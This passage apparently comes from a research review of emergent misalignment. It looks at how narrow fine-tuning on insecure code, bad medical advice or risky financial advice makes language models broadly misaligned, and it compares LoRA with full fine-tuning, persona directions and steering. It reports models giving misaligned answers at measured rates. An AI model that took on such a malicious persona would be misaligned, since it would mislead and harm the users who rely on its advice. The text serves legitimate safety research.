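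Experiments with harmless data suggest that v strongly affects how broad the misalignment becomes. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on advice that was appropriate in its own context, such as keeping research data so that others can reproduce the results. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data. On such privacy questions, the rate of misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. The researchers traced this to the similar activations that the two kinds of question produced in the original models. Yet no model gave more than 2% misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment, so the learned behaviour spread to related questions without making the models broadly malicious. The comparison with emergent misalignment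 is inexact, because the standard questions may lie further from this training data than from bad medical advice.

### Why training prefers the broad solution

Distance does not explain why a model learns anything as broad as malice when a habit of giving bad medical advice would fit the data. Perhaps no narrow solution exists, so Soligo and colleagues set out to construct one. Mixing good advice from other domains into the bad medical data did not work. (Kaczér and colleagues had much better results from mixing in general chat examples, and it isn't clear why the two differ.) Soligo and colleagues then penalised changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. In outline, training minimised

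L(bad medical advice) + β · KL(other domains)

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This produced a model with the narrow misalignment alone.

The researchers could then compare the two solutions on three measures:

- Efficiency is how far a solution lowers the training loss for a given size of weight change.
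- Stability is how little the training loss rises when one perturbs what the model has learned.
- Significance is how much a weight change of a given size alters the model's predictions on pretraining text.

The broad solution did better on all three.

Gradient descent tends to favour efficient solutions by itself. Suppose fitting the data requires a total effect of 1. A weight g produces 2 units of effect per unit of size through a broad route, and a weight n produces 1 unit through a narrow route. Either could produce the full effect alone, with g at 0.5 or n at 1. If both start at 0 and train together on a squared error, g grows twice as fast, and they end at 0.4 and 0.2. The broad route then produces 0.8 of the effect, although the narrow route alone would have fitted the data equally well.

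This part of the explanation is mechanical, but it assumes that the broad direction is the efficient one to learn. The significance measure suggests that this direction already affects many of the model's predictions about ordinary text. On a persona account, pretraining taught the model to represent malicious characters, which makes such a character easy to strengthen. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they have not validated them as predictors, and that they ran no pretraining experiments.

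Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a better-behaved solution without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, but no run combined lower training loss with clearly better behaviour elsewhere. In most of their experiments, lower training loss went with more misalignment. A different schedule may not change the route that training tends to take, so the search does not rule out a narrow solution like the one Soligo and colleagues reached with a penalty.

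### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

An efficient route should matter most when the training method allows few alternatives. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples with either a rank-32 LoRA adapter or full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. On the standard questions, 3.4% of answers were both coherent and misaligned with LoRA, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The difference held across repeated training runs, and full fine-tuning also produced little misalignment with other learning rates and longer training.

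They also measured how training moved the activations relative to a persona direction, which they computed in the same way as the misalignment directions above. At lower ranks, there was more misalignment and the activations moved further towards the persona.

| Training | Misaligned answers (%) | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4 | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4 | – |
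| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1 | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 | −0.10 |

(The LoRA rates come from a single run at each rank, which is why the figure for rank 32 differs from 3.4%.)

The movement away from the persona under full fine-tuning has little to do with insecure code, since the cosine, averaged over four runs, was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code. Only the movement towards the persona under LoRA depended on the code being insecure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the model's representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less, which is another reason to be cautious about such measurements.

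A low rank can favour a shared direction for purely geometric reasons. Suppose the data contain n kinds of security hole, each with its own input and output direction, all perpendicular. One further output direction, p, helps with every kind, but only c times as much as the dedicated direction does. In the full gradient, the share of the squared size that lies along p is

c²/(1 + c²)

A rank-1 adapter can change the output along only one direction. In the direction that lowers the loss fastest, the share of p is

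nc²/(1 + nc²)

The feature p could be a malicious character or anything else that helps with all the examples. For n = 4 and c = 0.5, its share is 50% at rank 1, 33% at rank 2 and 20% in the full gradient. With a hundred kinds of security hole, its share at rank 1 would be 96%. The calculation reproduces the weakening with rank, but not the reversal under full fine-tuning.

The effect of capacity is far from universal. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment from insecure code stayed at about 2% or below at every rank. Wang and colleagues, who used only full fine-tuning, found broad misalignment from insecure code in GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also list full fine-tuning for all twelve of their main models, and the four trained on insecure code had an average evil score of 27.7 on ordinary chat prompts. It is doubtful that one of those four was fully fine-tuned,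 because its entry refers to the set-up of Betley and colleagues, which Drake and Eberstadt describe as rank-32 LoRA. The other three are newer models from other families or generations, and Drake and Eberstadt limit their claim to Qwen2.5.

Full fine-tuning does not protect even Qwen2.5-32B from bad medical advice, which made about 22% of its answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the outcome depends on distance as well as capacity. On this view, bad medical advice lies close to broad misalignment, so any training method produces it. Insecure code lies further away, and training on it causes broad misalignment only when the adapter has too little capacity to learn a solution specific to insecure code. They treat this distance mainly as an intuition, because their direct measurement of it barely separated the two datasets. Explicit harmfulness does not explain how much misalignment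 a dataset causes, since they rated extreme-sports advice as more explicitly harmful than medical advice, yet it produced only 6.4% misaligned answers.

If this is right, capacity should make little difference when the training data are openly bad advice. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a check. They trained five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and compared the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject, p_in, with the rate on another subject, p_out. Under many training settings, the two rates approximately followed

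Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The slope β measures how quickly bad advice spreads as the model learns it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13, so capacity had little effect on the spread, as Drake and Eberstadt's account implies.

The choice of layers mattered more. Between medical and DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If both models give unsafe DIY advice 10% of the time when half of their medical answers are unsafe, training that raises the medical rate to 84% would raise the DIY rate to about 26% in the first model and 18% in the second. Neither a persona nor capacity obviously explains this difference. Steering with an unsafe direction worked best in the middle layers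 and showed no comparable decline with depth, so the layer where steering most easily elicits unsafe behaviour does not determine how far training spreads it.

### A persona as a loss-reducing shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation draws on both accounts. The persona already exists as a direction in the model, and training uses it when moving along it lowers the loss more cheaply than building something new. They call this a loss-reducing shortcut. To test it, they added a small amount s of the persona direction p̂ to the activations h and measured the slope

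dL(h + s·p̂)/ds

A negative slope means that moving towards the persona makes the training answers easier to predict. The slope for insecure code was −0.52 before fine-tuning and −0.004 after full fine-tuning. For a random direction, it was about 0 before fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned model fitted the data in another way, so moving towards the persona no longer helped.

The slope for secure code, −0.37, is a problem for this account. Moving towards the persona also made secure code easier to predict, about 70% as much, but LoRA training on secure code hardly moved the activations towards the persona (a cosine of 0.001). A favourable slope is not enough to make training move the activations that way. The persona direction may include something neutral that helps predict code in general.

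Drake and Eberstadt also compared the slopes across datasets, each measured after full fine-tuning. The sizes were 0.004 for code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice, the same order as the misalignment rates (0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%). Four items would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, and the researchers call this result tentative. Measuring the slope also requires a finished model, so developers cannot yet use it to predict misalignment before training. The slope was only 0.013 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, although that model gave misaligned answers about 24% of the time.

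Inoculation fits the shortcut account because it leaves little loss for the persona to reduce. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a requested security exercise, misalignment after LoRA training fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and the movement towards the persona nearly disappeared. Inoculation also lowered the share of the model's coherent code that was insecure, from 27.8% to 9.7%, so it was less selective than it appears from the misalignment figures alone.

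The explanation is mechanical in that training uses the persona only because it lowers the loss. But measuring the slope of the loss requires a direction, and Drake and Eberstadt found theirs by comparing misaligned answers with aligned ones. This required them to decide which answers counted as misaligned, but not to describe a character.

### Removing the shortcut and steering away from it

If the persona is a shortcut, blocking it should force the model to learn the narrow task another way. Drake and Eberstadt tested this in the experiment Nadaf cites. During training on insecure code, they projected a single persona direction out of the late layers' activations. They call the method persona-orthogonal fine-tuning, although it does not constrain the weight updates directly.

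Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA training, compared with 5.1% when the researchers removed a random direction. Insecure code made up 8.0% of coherent code, compared with 10.4% for the random control, so the model kept most of the narrow skill. Each condition had one training run, and a random direction is as weak a control here as in Nadaf's study.

In another experiment, steering away from the persona during training increased misalignment instead. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the persona vector from the activations, then tested the model without the subtraction. Misalignment rose from an average of 24.2% without steering to 49.7% with the stronger of two steering settings. The rise was between 23 and 27 percentage points in each of three training runs. Steering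 along random directions gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, below the rates without steering.

The arithmetic of preventative steering predicts this reversal. Suppose fitting the data requires a persona strength of 1. If steering adds 0.5 during training, the weights have to contribute only 0.5, but if it subtracts 0.5, they have to contribute 1.5. The weights' full contribution remains when the steering ends. The same arithmetic applies to any trait, so the reversal should also occur with writing in capital letters.

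The same arithmetic casts doubt on another of Drake and Eberstadt's conclusions. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, steering towards the persona while training on code did not create broad misalignment. They infer that pushing a model along this direction is not enough to install the trait. But this procedure is preventative steering, so we would expect the same result even if training could easily install the trait.

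Drake and Eberstadt also conclude from the reversal that removing the persona direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. However, subtracting a fixed vector still lets the gradient along the direction reach the earlier layers, so training can compensate by strengthening the persona. Projecting the direction out blocks that gradient, which removes the direct pressure to compensate. With Nadaf's projection, training on risky financial advice, which is also openly harmful, produced no misalignment. Testing whether removal backfires would require applying persona-orthogonal fine-tuning to the bad medical advice itself, but Drake and Eberstadt used it only on insecure code.
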